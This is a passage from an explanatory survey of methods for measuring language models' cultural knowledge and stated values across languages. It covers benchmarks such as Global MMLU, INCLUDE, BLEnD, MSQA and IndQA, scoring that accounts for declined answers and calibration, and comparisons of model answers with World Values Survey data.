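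In Telugu and Nepali, for example, the average gap was −1.22 on neutral questions but only −0.27 on cultural ones, which leaves a knowledge gap of +0.95. The raw score still matters most to a user in Nepal, who would on average get a better answer by translating a question into English. For a developer, the knowledge gap suggests that the model may already have much of the local knowledge and that better Nepali would make it available.

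The subtraction assumes that weak Nepali lowers a model's score as much on physics questions as on questions about a local festival, and that translation leaves difficulty unchanged. The neutral questions were translations from English, whereas the researchers translated the cultural ones from the local language into English. Any loss in translation would therefore lower local-language scores on neutral questions and English scores on cultural ones, and both effects would inflate the knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions and kept only good ones, which limits the problem but may not eliminate it.

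The cultural questions also named the country in the prompt. The results therefore show that a language can help a model retrieve local facts when the country is given, but not that the model would assume the right country when the prompt doesn't name it.

### Choosing which parts of the exchange to translate

Testers can separately vary the language of the instructions, the question and the answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) did so for the question and the answer. On questions tied to a particular language's culture, accuracy was highest when both were in that language, and matching only one gave part of the benefit. With each language's general strength held constant, matching both added 17 percentage points on Korean content, 19 on Hindi, and about 10 on Chinese and Japanese.

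*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) tested a system called JEV on questions about values, independently varying the language of the survey items and the language of the surrounding instructions between English and Arabic. It measured how much of the real difference between national profiles on Hofstede's dimensions JEV reproduced.

| | English instructions | Arabic instructions |
|---|---|---|
| English items | 103.5% | 97.2% |
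| Arabic items | 71.6% | 70.2% |

Translating the instructions hardly mattered, but translating the items removed more than a quarter of the difference. For two statements, about avoiding having two bosses and never breaking an organisation's rules, it removed practically all of it. A tester who had translated the whole prompt at once could not have known whether the items or the instructions caused the reduction.

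### Removing names and wording

A model's answers may change with the language without becoming more accurate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) crossed four societies with four survey languages and found that local-language prompts produced more variation between societies than English prompts did. The extra variation brought the answers closer to real differences between the societies in only two of the four models.

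In stories and advice, readers may also mistake familiar names for cultural understanding. A model can write the same story in three languages, calling the lawyer Ms Brown in one, Monsieur Léon in another and Grandma Li's son in the third. A grader who reads the three versions in their original languages may well credit the model with knowing three cultures.

In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a control for this as part of an audit of 89,253 outputs from 12 models. The models completed sentences and wrote stories and news reports about 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. The researchers then used language models to extract "cultural markers" from the stories and reports, such as foods, festivals, institutions, personal names and values. They found 4,562 markers, but only 6.6 percent of these texts contained any.

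The markers initially seemed to be good evidence of local grounding. On a seven-point scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated them an average of 2.4 to 4.8 points more relevant to the culture associated with the prompt's language than to the other two. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify each marker's source language, and repeated the test after removing surface cues.

| Version of the marker | Source language identified correctly |
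|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names masked | 55.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

About two thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing disappeared once it could no longer use wording and names. Some real difference seems to remain, since 55.8 percent is still well above chance. For instance, one of the Chinese markers was "collective dedication", which contains no name and keeps its meaning in English.

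The drop probably overstates how much of the difference was superficial. The masking covered places, institutions and events as well as people, and a story that sends its hero to the right kind of local school shows some knowledge of the culture. Feng and colleagues also tested single markers instead of whole stories, so they could not detect culture in the plot, such as who makes a decision or who apologises to whom. A tester interested in conduct should translate and mask complete texts.

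The same control can be much weaker in one language than in another. In a separate test, the researchers deleted names and words such as "she" or "woman" from stories and trained a classifier to identify the main character's gender. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the deletions lowered its score from 0.999 to 0.634 in English but only from 0.998 to 0.994 in French, because French adjectives and participles still revealed the gender. A tester should therefore check that the control works in each language before comparing them.

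The practical way to test advice or stories is to translate all answers into one language, make a copy of each with neutral labels in place of the names, and have graders score both versions without knowing which language the user wrote in. If an answer seems locally appropriate only when the names are visible, the model has probably changed little besides the names.

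## Testing cultural knowledge

A tester can check whether a model knows a country's history, customs and institutions by translating existing questions into the local language or by having new ones written in that language from local sources. Translation is cheap and gives every language the same questions, but those questions still cover whatever interested their original writers. New questions are more likely to be about local life, but they make scores in different languages hard to compare.

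### What translated questions test

Developers often translate MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) checked how much of it depends on local knowledge. They drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people judge whether each one required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. For 28 percent of the questions, a majority said it did.

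Of the questions that needed knowledge of one region, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe. Nearly three quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. The instructions for one subject, Moral Scenarios, are to apply "moral standards in the US". Correct answers to these questions in Yoruba show that a model can read Yoruba and has learned a good deal about the United States, but not that it has learned anything about Nigeria.

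The problem is concentrated in certain subjects. The annotators marked 68 percent of the humanities questions as culturally sensitive, but only about 3 percent of those in science, technology and mathematics. A translated physics test can therefore be a fair test of physics in another language if the translation is good. Paid reviewers who checked machine translations into Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish edited 38.5 percent of them.

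Singh and colleagues also argue that the culturally sensitive questions distort comparisons between models. When they ranked 14 models in each language, the ranking on these questions differed from the ranking on the full sample by an average of 5.7 changes, compared with 3.4 for the neutral questions. Part of the gap between the two figures arises because the neutral questions make up 72 percent of the full sample, so a ranking based on them could hardly differ much from the overall one. The audit is therefore better evidence of what MMLU covers than of how much it distorts model rankings.

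### Questions from local sources

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) avoids translation by using 197,243 questions from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 52 countries and 44 languages. The researchers classed 34.4 percent of the questions as independent of region, such as those on mathematics, and 35.2 percent as concerning local rules and procedures or a region's culture and history. The rest might need some regional context. These shares are approximate because the researchers labelled whole exams rather than individual questions. The smaller set they used to test models favours regional subjects.

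Exams also leave out most of daily life. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *BLEnD*, the set of everyday questions that Ying and colleagues later extended, by asking local people to write questions such as what preschool children usually eat as a snack. They turned these into 500 templates, inserted the name of each of 16 countries or regions, and had five people from each place answer. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any answer they gave. On average, about three of the five gave the most popular answer to a question, so people from the same place often disagreed.

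The most useful comparison is between places that share a language. GPT-4 scored 31.6 points higher on questions about South Korea than on questions about North Korea. Both sets were in Korean, so its command of the language can't explain much of a gap that large. The North Korean reference answers are less reliable because the researchers could find few people to give them, but scores for Spain and Mexico also differed, by 4.4 points.

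CulturalBench (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) covers topics from food to greetings in 45 regions. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that people scored 92.4 percent on the benchmark's 1,696 questions, while leading models of the time scored between 28.7 and 61.5 percent. Models had particular trouble with questions that have several right answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use.

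The BLEnD and CulturalBench figures describe models that are now several generations old. Scores on the exam benchmarks have since risen, leaving little room for improvement. GPT-4o scored about 77 percent on INCLUDE in 2024. Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5 percent on INCLUDE and 93.2 percent on Global MMLU, according to the Hacker News discussion *System Card*. Anthropic still lists both tests in the multilingual section of its system card for the later Claude Opus 5. High scores on these tests are good evidence that a model can pass exams in many languages, but the tests no longer distinguish the leading models, and only some of the questions concern local culture.

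### How MSQA works

MSQA (July 2026) is a harder test, with 1,064 natively sourced questions in 11 languages. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, built it to challenge the inference from fluency to culture, which they call the "Illusion of Cultural Alignment". They produced the questions in five stages:

1. The team collected material in each language from encyclopedias, academic papers, government sites, dictionaries, news media and local forums.
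2. Native speakers wrote questions and answers from this material, each with at least one source.
3. Web searches and a language model checked that each answer was correct and unique. GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Doubao then each tried the question five times, and the team reviewed questions that a model answered correctly more than three times.
4. Inspectors checked the wording, the cultural content and the sources, and looked for one or two further sources.
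5. Native speakers reviewed the questions again for accuracy and respect.

Each question has one short answer, which must have been settled by the end of 2023 and must not change over time. The questions cover history, beliefs, social customs, language, and cultural products such as crafts and brands. One question in Malay asks how many times Murut Kolor mourners finally strike a certain gong when a man has died, and how many for a woman. Another, in Portuguese, asks for a Brazilian idiom that expresses anger.

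Each of the 21 models answered every question five times in the question's original language, which gave 5,320 answers per model. The models had to write their own answers, so they could not gain points by guessing among options. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each reply contained the reference answer, allowing for different spellings and names.

### Scoring a model that declines to answer

A model can answer an open question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or decline to answer. If the tester counts only correct answers, a model that admits ignorance scores no better than one that invents a custom. Counting only errors lets a model score well by declining often. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had the lowest hallucination rate among the frontier models in one comparison, at 23 percent, but *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* attributes this partly to the model declining more than half of the prompts.

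Chen and colleagues combine two measures. One is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the other is the share it gets right when it does answer:

correct when answering = correct / (100 − declined)

Their main score, F, is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower one:

F = 2 × correct × correct when answering / (correct + correct when answering)

For Claude Opus 4.7, which was right 39.5 percent of the time and declined 38.8 percent of the time, the calculation is:

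correct when answering = 39.5 / (100 − 38.8) = 64.5 percent

F = 2 × 39.5 × 64.5 / (39.5 + 64.5) = 49.0

GPT-5.5 almost never declined, so its two measures nearly coincide.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39.5% | 55.1% |
| Declined | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Wrong | 21.7% | 43.2% |
| Correct when answering | 64.5% | 56.1% |
| F | 49.0 | 55.6 |

GPT-5.5 has the higher F-score, but it also gave about twice as many wrong answers as Opus 4.7. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, Opus 4.7 scores higher, with 39.5 − 21.7 = 17.8 points against 55.1 − 43.2 = 11.9. The two models tie when a wrong answer subtracts about 0.73 points. Someone writing a pub quiz can check the answers and might prefer GPT-5.5, while someone choosing words for a condolence card might prefer a model that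 declines to answer when uncertain. Testers should publish the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions, so that readers can apply their own penalty for wrong answers.

### Reading the scores by language

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall F-score, 68.7, well ahead of GPT-5.5. The table shows five of the 21 models in six of the languages.

| Model | Overall | English | Chinese | French | Korean | Japanese | Thai |
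|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 74.9 | 56.8 | 79.7 | 73.9 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 66.5 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 38.6 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.8 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 55.1 | 45.8 | 34.9 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 11.3 | 68.9 | 62.8 | 42.0 | 16.9 |

Four of the five models scored higher in French than in English, but the questions differ between languages, as they do in *CultureScope*. Chen and colleagues report that the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier than average and the Japanese set is harder.

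Comparisons between models in the same language are again more reliable. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same overall score, but DeepSeek scores 12.6 points higher in Chinese and 13.9 points lower in Korean. A buyer in Seoul who relied on the overall scores, or on a test in English, would have missed the gap in Korean. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to the models' training data, although they didn't examine it.

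Small differences in score mean little. In a check on 15 models, the margin of error for the whole test averaged about 2.5 points in either direction. Each language has only 80 to 151 questions, so the margin for a single language should be roughly 7 to 9 points.

Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 and 51.0. Such a large loss of knowledge would be odd, and the low Chinese score is largely due to the model declining to answer. The researchers don't report how often each model declined in each language, but their other figures limit what those rates could be. If Opus 4.7 had declined equally often in every language, it would have answered about 36 percent of all questions correctly, given its F-scores by language. It actually answered 39.5 percent correctly, which is possible only if it declined mostly in the languages where it scored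 lowest. Even if it declined as many questions in Thai, Russian, Malay and Japanese as the figures allow, it must have declined more than half of the Chinese ones. The model may have been unsure, or something about its training or the test set-up may have made it more reluctant to answer in Chinese.

### Confidence and repeated answers

Wrong answers would do less harm if models signalled their doubts. Chen and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and measured calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

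expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 answers with 95 percent confidence and gets 40 percent of them right. It gives the other 40 with 55 percent confidence and gets 50 percent of them right. The weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 5 = 35 percentage points.

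That is close to the study's best result, 34.1 for a version of GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 39.1 and Qwen3-Next 68.2. Most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they stated more than 90 percent confidence. On questions like these, a model's stated confidence is little reason to trust its answer.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary cultural questions, because screening out questions that models answer correctly makes the models look overconfident. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90 percent sure of each of 1,000 answers will get about 900 right. If the question writers then discard 800 of the questions it got right, it will be right on only about half of the remaining 200, but still 90 percent sure of each answer. MSQA's writers screened questions less mechanically and used only three models to do it, but their screening still makes models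 look more overconfident. The researchers also didn't measure calibration on equally hard questions without cultural content, so the overconfidence may not be specific to culture.

Another way to detect a shaky answer is to ask the same question repeatedly. Chen and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per question and calculated upper and lower limits on accuracy. For the upper limit, a question counts as correct if any answer is right, and for the lower limit, only if all are. The limits were far apart, which the researchers interpret as a sign of unstable knowledge.

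A wide gap is almost inevitable with so many attempts, though. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, then over N independent attempts

best case = 1 − (1 − p)^N

worst case = p^N

Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt. Over eight attempts, its best-case score, which requires only one correct answer, is 99.6 percent, and its worst-case score, which requires all eight to be correct, is 0.4 percent. Even a model that is right nine times in ten would pass the worst-case test on only 3 percent of questions after 32 attempts. Reporting how often the model answers each question correctly is more informative. A model that always knows half the answers is very different from one that gets every answer right half the time, but both score 50 percent, and a user who asks once cannot tell them apart.

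### Translation and web search

The researchers also tried translating the MSQA questions into English, supplying the results of a standard web search, and doing both.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | 21.1 | 25.9 |
| English translation | 25.5 | 25.8 |

Translation alone raised the score by 4.4 points, which suggests that weaker command of the language accounts for part of the failure. English web pages that state the answers probably don't explain the improvement, since the researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. The crossed designs described earlier give a better estimate of how much of the failure is due to language.

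Search helped by a similar amount in the original language but added almost nothing after translation. With search, GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 18.5 percent. Chen and colleagues don't explain why DeepSeek's score here is less than half its result in the main test, so these scores are best compared only with each other.

The researchers conclude that search only partly solves the problem, but they tested just one search system and supplied its results in advance. A current assistant can often reformulate a query, open pages and try again. Since the question writers attached a source to every answer, a better search should find more of the answers. If users will have access to search, the tester should run the test with the same search tool, then again without search to measure how many questions the model can answer from its training alone.

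### What a low score on MSQA proves

MSQA shows that leading models lack many specific local facts and often state wrong ones with confidence. The larger claim, that their fluency conceals a cultural gap, needs a comparison with fluency, which the researchers didn't measure. They compared the models' rankings on MSQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in English, and found that the rankings changed. For example, a version of Qwen3.5 Plus fell from second place to eighth. But SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, which a model can lack and still write perfect English.

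They also did not report how well people do. GPT-5.5 scored 62.4 in Korean, but many Koreans might score lower, since the hardest questions cover obscure institutions and folklore. English speakers would have the same difficulty with a question about the symbol in a British pottery's 1947 maker's mark. The score therefore does not show that GPT-5.5 knows much less about Korea than Koreans do. A human score, like the one for CulturalBench, would have shown whether the models fall short of ordinary local knowledge or only of specialist knowledge.

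Screening the questions with GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Doubao may also have affected the ranking. Later models from the same families probably share some of their gaps in knowledge, which puts them at a disadvantage against Gemini and Claude. The size of this effect is unknown.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the grader and the top scorer, but bias toward its own answers is unlikely to explain its 13-point lead. In a check of 600 answers, human annotators agreed with its grades 98 percent of the time, and the rate was the same for its own answers. The check excluded the English and Chinese questions and covered only whether an answer was correct. The F-score also depends on whether the grader counts a reply that is not correct as wrong or as declined, and the researchers report no human check of that distinction. The distinction matters most for models that declined often, such as Opus 4.7.

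The reference answers can be wrong too. One question in the paper's list of typical errors asks when Brazil became a kingdom united with Portugal, and the list gives the answer as 1916 instead of 1815. If the benchmark contains the same mistake, a model that answers 1815 will be marked wrong. A tester who adopts a benchmark should have local readers check a sample of the answers, starting with questions where several strong models are all marked wrong.

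Chen and colleagues call local knowledge necessary but not sufficient for cultural alignment. One of their examples is a Japanese shopping assistant that recommends a condolence envelope with the wrong kind of knot, one used for occasions people hope will recur. A model needs to know the difference between the knots to give good advice reliably, but it may still fail to apply that knowledge. The argument is convincing for facts that bear on what the user is doing. It is weaker for MSQA as a whole, which includes questions about facts few users need, such as the date of a nineteenth-century doctors' congress in Tver.

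### Grading explanations with expert rubrics

Questions with one short answer don't test knowledge that takes a paragraph to express, such as why a community observes a ritual. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions in 12 languages used in India. For each question, of the kind that needs a fuller answer, Indian experts wrote an ideal answer and a rubric listing what a good answer should include or avoid. The 261 experts included journalists, scholars and artists, and they also wrote the questions. Each criterion in a rubric is worth points according to its importance, and a model decides which criteria an answer meets.

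In an invented example, a Tamil question asks why households draw a pattern called a kolam at the threshold. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining that it expresses welcome and a wish for prosperity, 2 for mentioning rice flour, and 3 for not limiting the custom to one festival. An answer that meets the first two criteria but ties the custom to a single festival scores 7 out of 10.

A rubric allows partial credit and shows what an answer lacked. But the result then depends on one expert's view of what matters, although other experts reviewed the questions. Someone from another caste, region or generation might write a different rubric.

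For IndQA, OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for improvement, but the company acknowledges that it may put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors. OpenAI intends to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models, and warns against using it to rank languages because each language has different questions.

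### Questions that separate one model from another

Branco and colleagues criticize BLEnD for encouraging generalizations and tourist clichés, because it asks what people in a country usually do. Reusing the same questions for every country also produces odd ones, such as what Chinese people eat as the main dish at Thanksgiving. They also argue that models' scores hardly differ on tests of encyclopedic facts, because the answers are all over the web and nearly every model has learned them.

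Researchers wrote guidelines for questions that discriminate better, and used them to build a test of 327 questions about Portugal. Each question should have one short, factual answer that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal would know. It should sound like casual conversation, without naming the country, and should have a different answer in other Portuguese-speaking countries. Ideally, ChatGPT and similar models should get it wrong. One example is "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" Portugal's was in 1910, and Brazil became a republic in 1889.

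The researchers compared this test with a Portuguese version of BLEnD. They ran each test with the questions alone and again with an added instruction to assume a Portuguese context. Gervásio 70B is a version of Llama 70B with extra training for European Portuguese.

| Model | New test, question alone | New test, with instruction | BLEnD version, question alone | BLEnD version, with instruction |
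|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.4% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

When given only the questions, Gervásio and Llama score 14 points apart on the new test, compared with less than 2 on the BLEnD version. Branco and colleagues consider this wider gap evidence that their guidelines work, and they call the higher scores with the instruction inflated.

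For a test of knowledge, though, the scores with the instruction are more relevant. Gemini evidently had the knowledge to answer most of the questions but didn't default to Portugal without the instruction. When both had the instruction, Llama did slightly better than Gervásio, so Gervásio's extra training seems to have changed its default country more than its knowledge. The instruction made little difference on the BLEnD version because its questions generally name the country already. Romanou and colleagues similarly found that telling GPT-4o to consider the region changed its INCLUDE score by only about a point.

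Most tests of cultural knowledge would benefit from requiring that any local person should know the answer, because a low score then has a clear meaning. The rule about leaving out the country's name suits tests of a model's defaults. A tester can use the same questions for both purposes by asking each one with and without the country's name and reporting the two scores separately.

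## Comparing a model's stated values with survey data

Most researchers measure cultural alignment by giving a model the questions from an international survey and checking which countries' answers its responses resemble. This measures only the values the model states when asked. A question about whether divorce is justifiable, for example, doesn't test how the model treats a user who is getting divorced.

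### How the comparison works

The test has four steps:

1. Choose survey questions that people in many countries have answered.
2. Put the questions to the model, usually several times.
3. Turn its replies into numbers, such as the share that choose each option, an average score or a position on a map.
4. Calculate how far these numbers are from each country's.

The tester's choices at every step affect the result. If all countries agree on a question, a model's answer can't show which country it resembles, so testers tend to pick divisive questions. The result then applies only to divisive topics. Some questions also assume that the respondent is a person, such as those about pride in one's nationality or having signed a petition. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, and changed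 phrases such as "your life" to "human life". These edits make refusals less common, but people and models then answer slightly different questions.

The tester must also decide whose opinion to ask for. They can ask for the model's own view, tell it to answer as an average person, or have it imagine several respondents, as Rystrøm and colleagues did. The answers may differ for good reason, since a model can accurately describe what people think without giving those views as its own.

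*Measuring the Machine* (2026) recommends the World Values Survey for such tests because its questions have passed extensive checks of reliability and validity. But those checks were on people, mostly in face-to-face interviews, and don't show that a model's answer reflects a stable attitude. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) notes that even for people, researchers disagree about how well surveys can compare values across cultures, a problem known as measurement invariance. If "democracy" means different things to respondents in two countries, part of the gap between the countries' averages comes from that difference in meaning.

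### Comparing the spread of answers

An early and influential version of the test is GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with the answers people gave in each country. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,203 of the questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes and 353 from the World Values Survey. They asked one of Anthropic's models the questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. This method gives the full spread of answers without repeating the questions, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

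The researchers then compared the model's spread, P, with a country's, Q. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each is from the midpoint between them, M:

M = (P + Q) / 2

distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

similarity = 1 − distance

With base-2 logarithms, similarity ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical answers). A country's overall score is its average similarity across the questions.

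One question asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the midpoint is 21.3 percent for the economy and 78.7 percent for democracy. The two sums in the formula are then about 0.267 and 0.145, so

distance = √(½ × 0.267 + ½ × 0.145) = 0.45

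and the similarity is 0.55. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Country | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 |

The United States is closest to the model. But the same formula gives a similarity of 0.63 between Americans and Russians, so on this question Americans resembled Russians more than they resembled the model. Some country always ranks first, even if the model is far from all of them, so testers should also report how similar the countries are to one another.

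Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make Russia the closest match. Durmus and colleagues also shuffled the answer options and found that their main conclusions largely held. They tested a single model from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers still use the questions.

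### Placing a model on the cultural map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They asked the models the ten survey questions behind the map, which cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national priorities and the qualities children should learn. They told the model that it was "an average human being", or described it with one of nine similar phrases, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen".

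To place a model, the researchers first expressed each answer relative to the human answers:

standardised answer = (model's answer − human average) / human standard deviation

They then multiplied each standardised answer by a weight and added up the results. The weights come from principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, which finds the combinations of questions that account for most of the variation among survey respondents. One set of weights gives the self-expression score and another the secular-rational score. Finally, they rescaled both to the units of the published map:

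self-expression = 1.81 × first score + 0.38

secular-rational = 1.61 × second score − 0.01

The example below uses three questions and invented figures. Higher answers mean more acceptance, more political activity and more happiness.

| Question | Model's answer | Human average | Standard deviation | Standardised answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1–10) | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
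| Have you signed a petition? (1–3) | 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| How happy are you? (1–4) | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The first score is 1.1, so the model's self-expression value is 1.81 × 1.1 + 0.38 = 2.37. Suppose that its second score is 0.5, which gives a secular-rational value of 0.80. If a country is at 1.17 and −0.10, the distance between them is

√((2.37 − 1.17)² + (0.80 + 0.10)²) = 1.5

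If the model had answered 7 instead of 10 to the question on homosexuality, its position on the map would have moved 0.72 units. Each answer has less effect on the real map, which uses ten questions, but changing one can still matter.

GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. The difference between those distances is large enough to take seriously, unlike the difference between Finland and Andorra, which was 0.21 from GPT-4o. All five models leaned towards self-expression values and were nearest to English-speaking or Protestant European countries or their neighbours on the map. Their positions on the other axis varied, with no trend over time.

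The instruction to answer as an average human being makes the result harder to interpret. The average person in the world doesn't have Finnish values, so a model that followed the instruction accurately should have landed near the middle of the map. GPT-4o's answers may reflect values from its training or an inaccurate estimate of what most people think. To find out which, a tester should ask separately for the model's own view and its estimate of the average person's view.

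The map's two axes account for only 39 percent of the variation among individuals in Tao and colleagues' data, much less than the share they explain between countries. So two people, or two models, can have the same position on the map and still disagree on several questions.

### Claude's answers to 55 questions

Pourdavood used a larger set of questions and newer models. He chose 55 World Values Survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries differ strongly. They cover morality, gender, religion, tolerance, politics and the economy. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each question five times, with instructions to choose the option that best represented its view, and gave usable answers to 52 of them.

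Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States ranked 14th, at 0.77, and Pakistan and Libya were near the bottom, at 0.29 and 0.28. The margins of error for Germany and the United States overlap widely, so the order among the leading countries is uncertain, but the correlation is clearly higher for Germany than for Libya. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very similar answers.

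Pourdavood's most striking claim is that Claude's answers often fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. This happened on 31 of the 47 questions that Claude answered more than once. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

Comparing Claude, a single respondent, with national averages exaggerates how unusual it is. In the country with the average of 9.02, more than half of respondents must have answered 9 or 10, so Claude's answer is ordinary there. The problem is worse for questions with only two options. Eight of the 55 questions concern unwanted neighbours, and on the one about accepting drug addicts, national averages ran from 1.01 to 1.64 when the only possible answers were 1 and 2. Any respondent who always gave the same answer would fall outside that range, whichever option they chose.

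Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may inflate the result, and that Claude may lack the ambivalence that makes people moderate their answers. A fairer test would count how many individual respondents in each country are as permissive as Claude across all the questions. In the existing data, Claude gave the same answer all five times to 40 of the 47 questions. With so little spread, it would be a poor stand-in for a population even if its average matched.

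When Pourdavood removed the instruction to choose an option, refusals rose from 14.9 to 44.4 percent of replies. Most of the extra refusals were on questions about religion and tolerance. On the 33 questions that Claude answered in both conditions, its two sets of answers correlated at 0.98. The instruction therefore greatly changed which questions Claude answered but had little effect on the values it stated.

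The study also turned each question into a request for advice, such as a parent asking what to do after a son says he is gay. Another copy of Claude rated the values implied by the advice, and a human coder who rated 40 of the replies largely agreed with its ratings. Adding "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 countries to the request usually didn't change the rating. The rating changed in 138 of the 545 cases with survey data for comparison, and 83 of those changes were towards the named country's average. Claude gave only one reply to each version, so some of these changes may be random.

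Pourdavood suggests that Anthropic's written principles for Claude may have reinforced a Western lean that was already in the training data. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it. Establishing it would require comparing Claude with a similar model trained without those principles.

### Asking in each country's language

If fluency brought cultural alignment, a model answering in each country's language should reproduce the differences between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They asked it 13 questions about whether actions such as tax evasion, divorce and political violence are justifiable, using the survey's official wording in each language. The model answered each question ten times per language. For countries with several survey languages, the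 researchers weighted the results by the share of questionnaires in each language.

The model's answers varied substantially between languages, so it wasn't just translating one fixed opinion. But the variation didn't match the differences between nations. Suppose people in one country rate divorce at 8 and people in another rate it at 2. If a model answers 6 in the first country's language and 5 in the second's, its answers do vary with the language, but they differ by only 1 point where the two populations differ by 6.

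The researchers calculated the distance between every pair of countries from the survey answers and again from the model's answers:

distance between two countries = √(average over the questions of (difference in score)²)

In the model's answers, countries classed as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) were closer to the rest than they are in the survey. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The model's answers matched the survey best for English-speaking and Western European countries.

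The pattern depended on the topic, which an average over all 13 questions would have hidden. The model condemned bribery, tax evasion and fare dodging in almost every language, more strongly than most populations do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's do.

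The study's design explains part of the lost difference. Spain, Mexico and Argentina share a language, so the model's scores for them are almost the same whatever their populations think. English also accounted for 86 percent of the questionnaires in Kenya and 55 percent in Nigeria, which brings the model's scores for these countries closer to its scores for Britain and the United States. The result is still relevant to a Kenyan who writes in English without naming a country, but it doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of Kenyan values. Vicario and colleagues tested only one model, which was small and is now old.

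### The same model can look close or distant

All these results depend on how the tester collects the answers. Libovický compared four small models with survey data from several countries, changing only two settings. The first was whether the model explained its reasons before giving a score. The second was whether it gave its most likely reply or sampled replies in proportion to their probability, as chatbots normally do. Libovický measured the mean squared difference between the model's answers and the national averages, with every answer rescaled to between 0 and 1. The table shows this difference for one model, from the French company Mistral, compared with the United States.

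| | Score only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely reply | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| Sampled replies | 0.041 | 0.022 |

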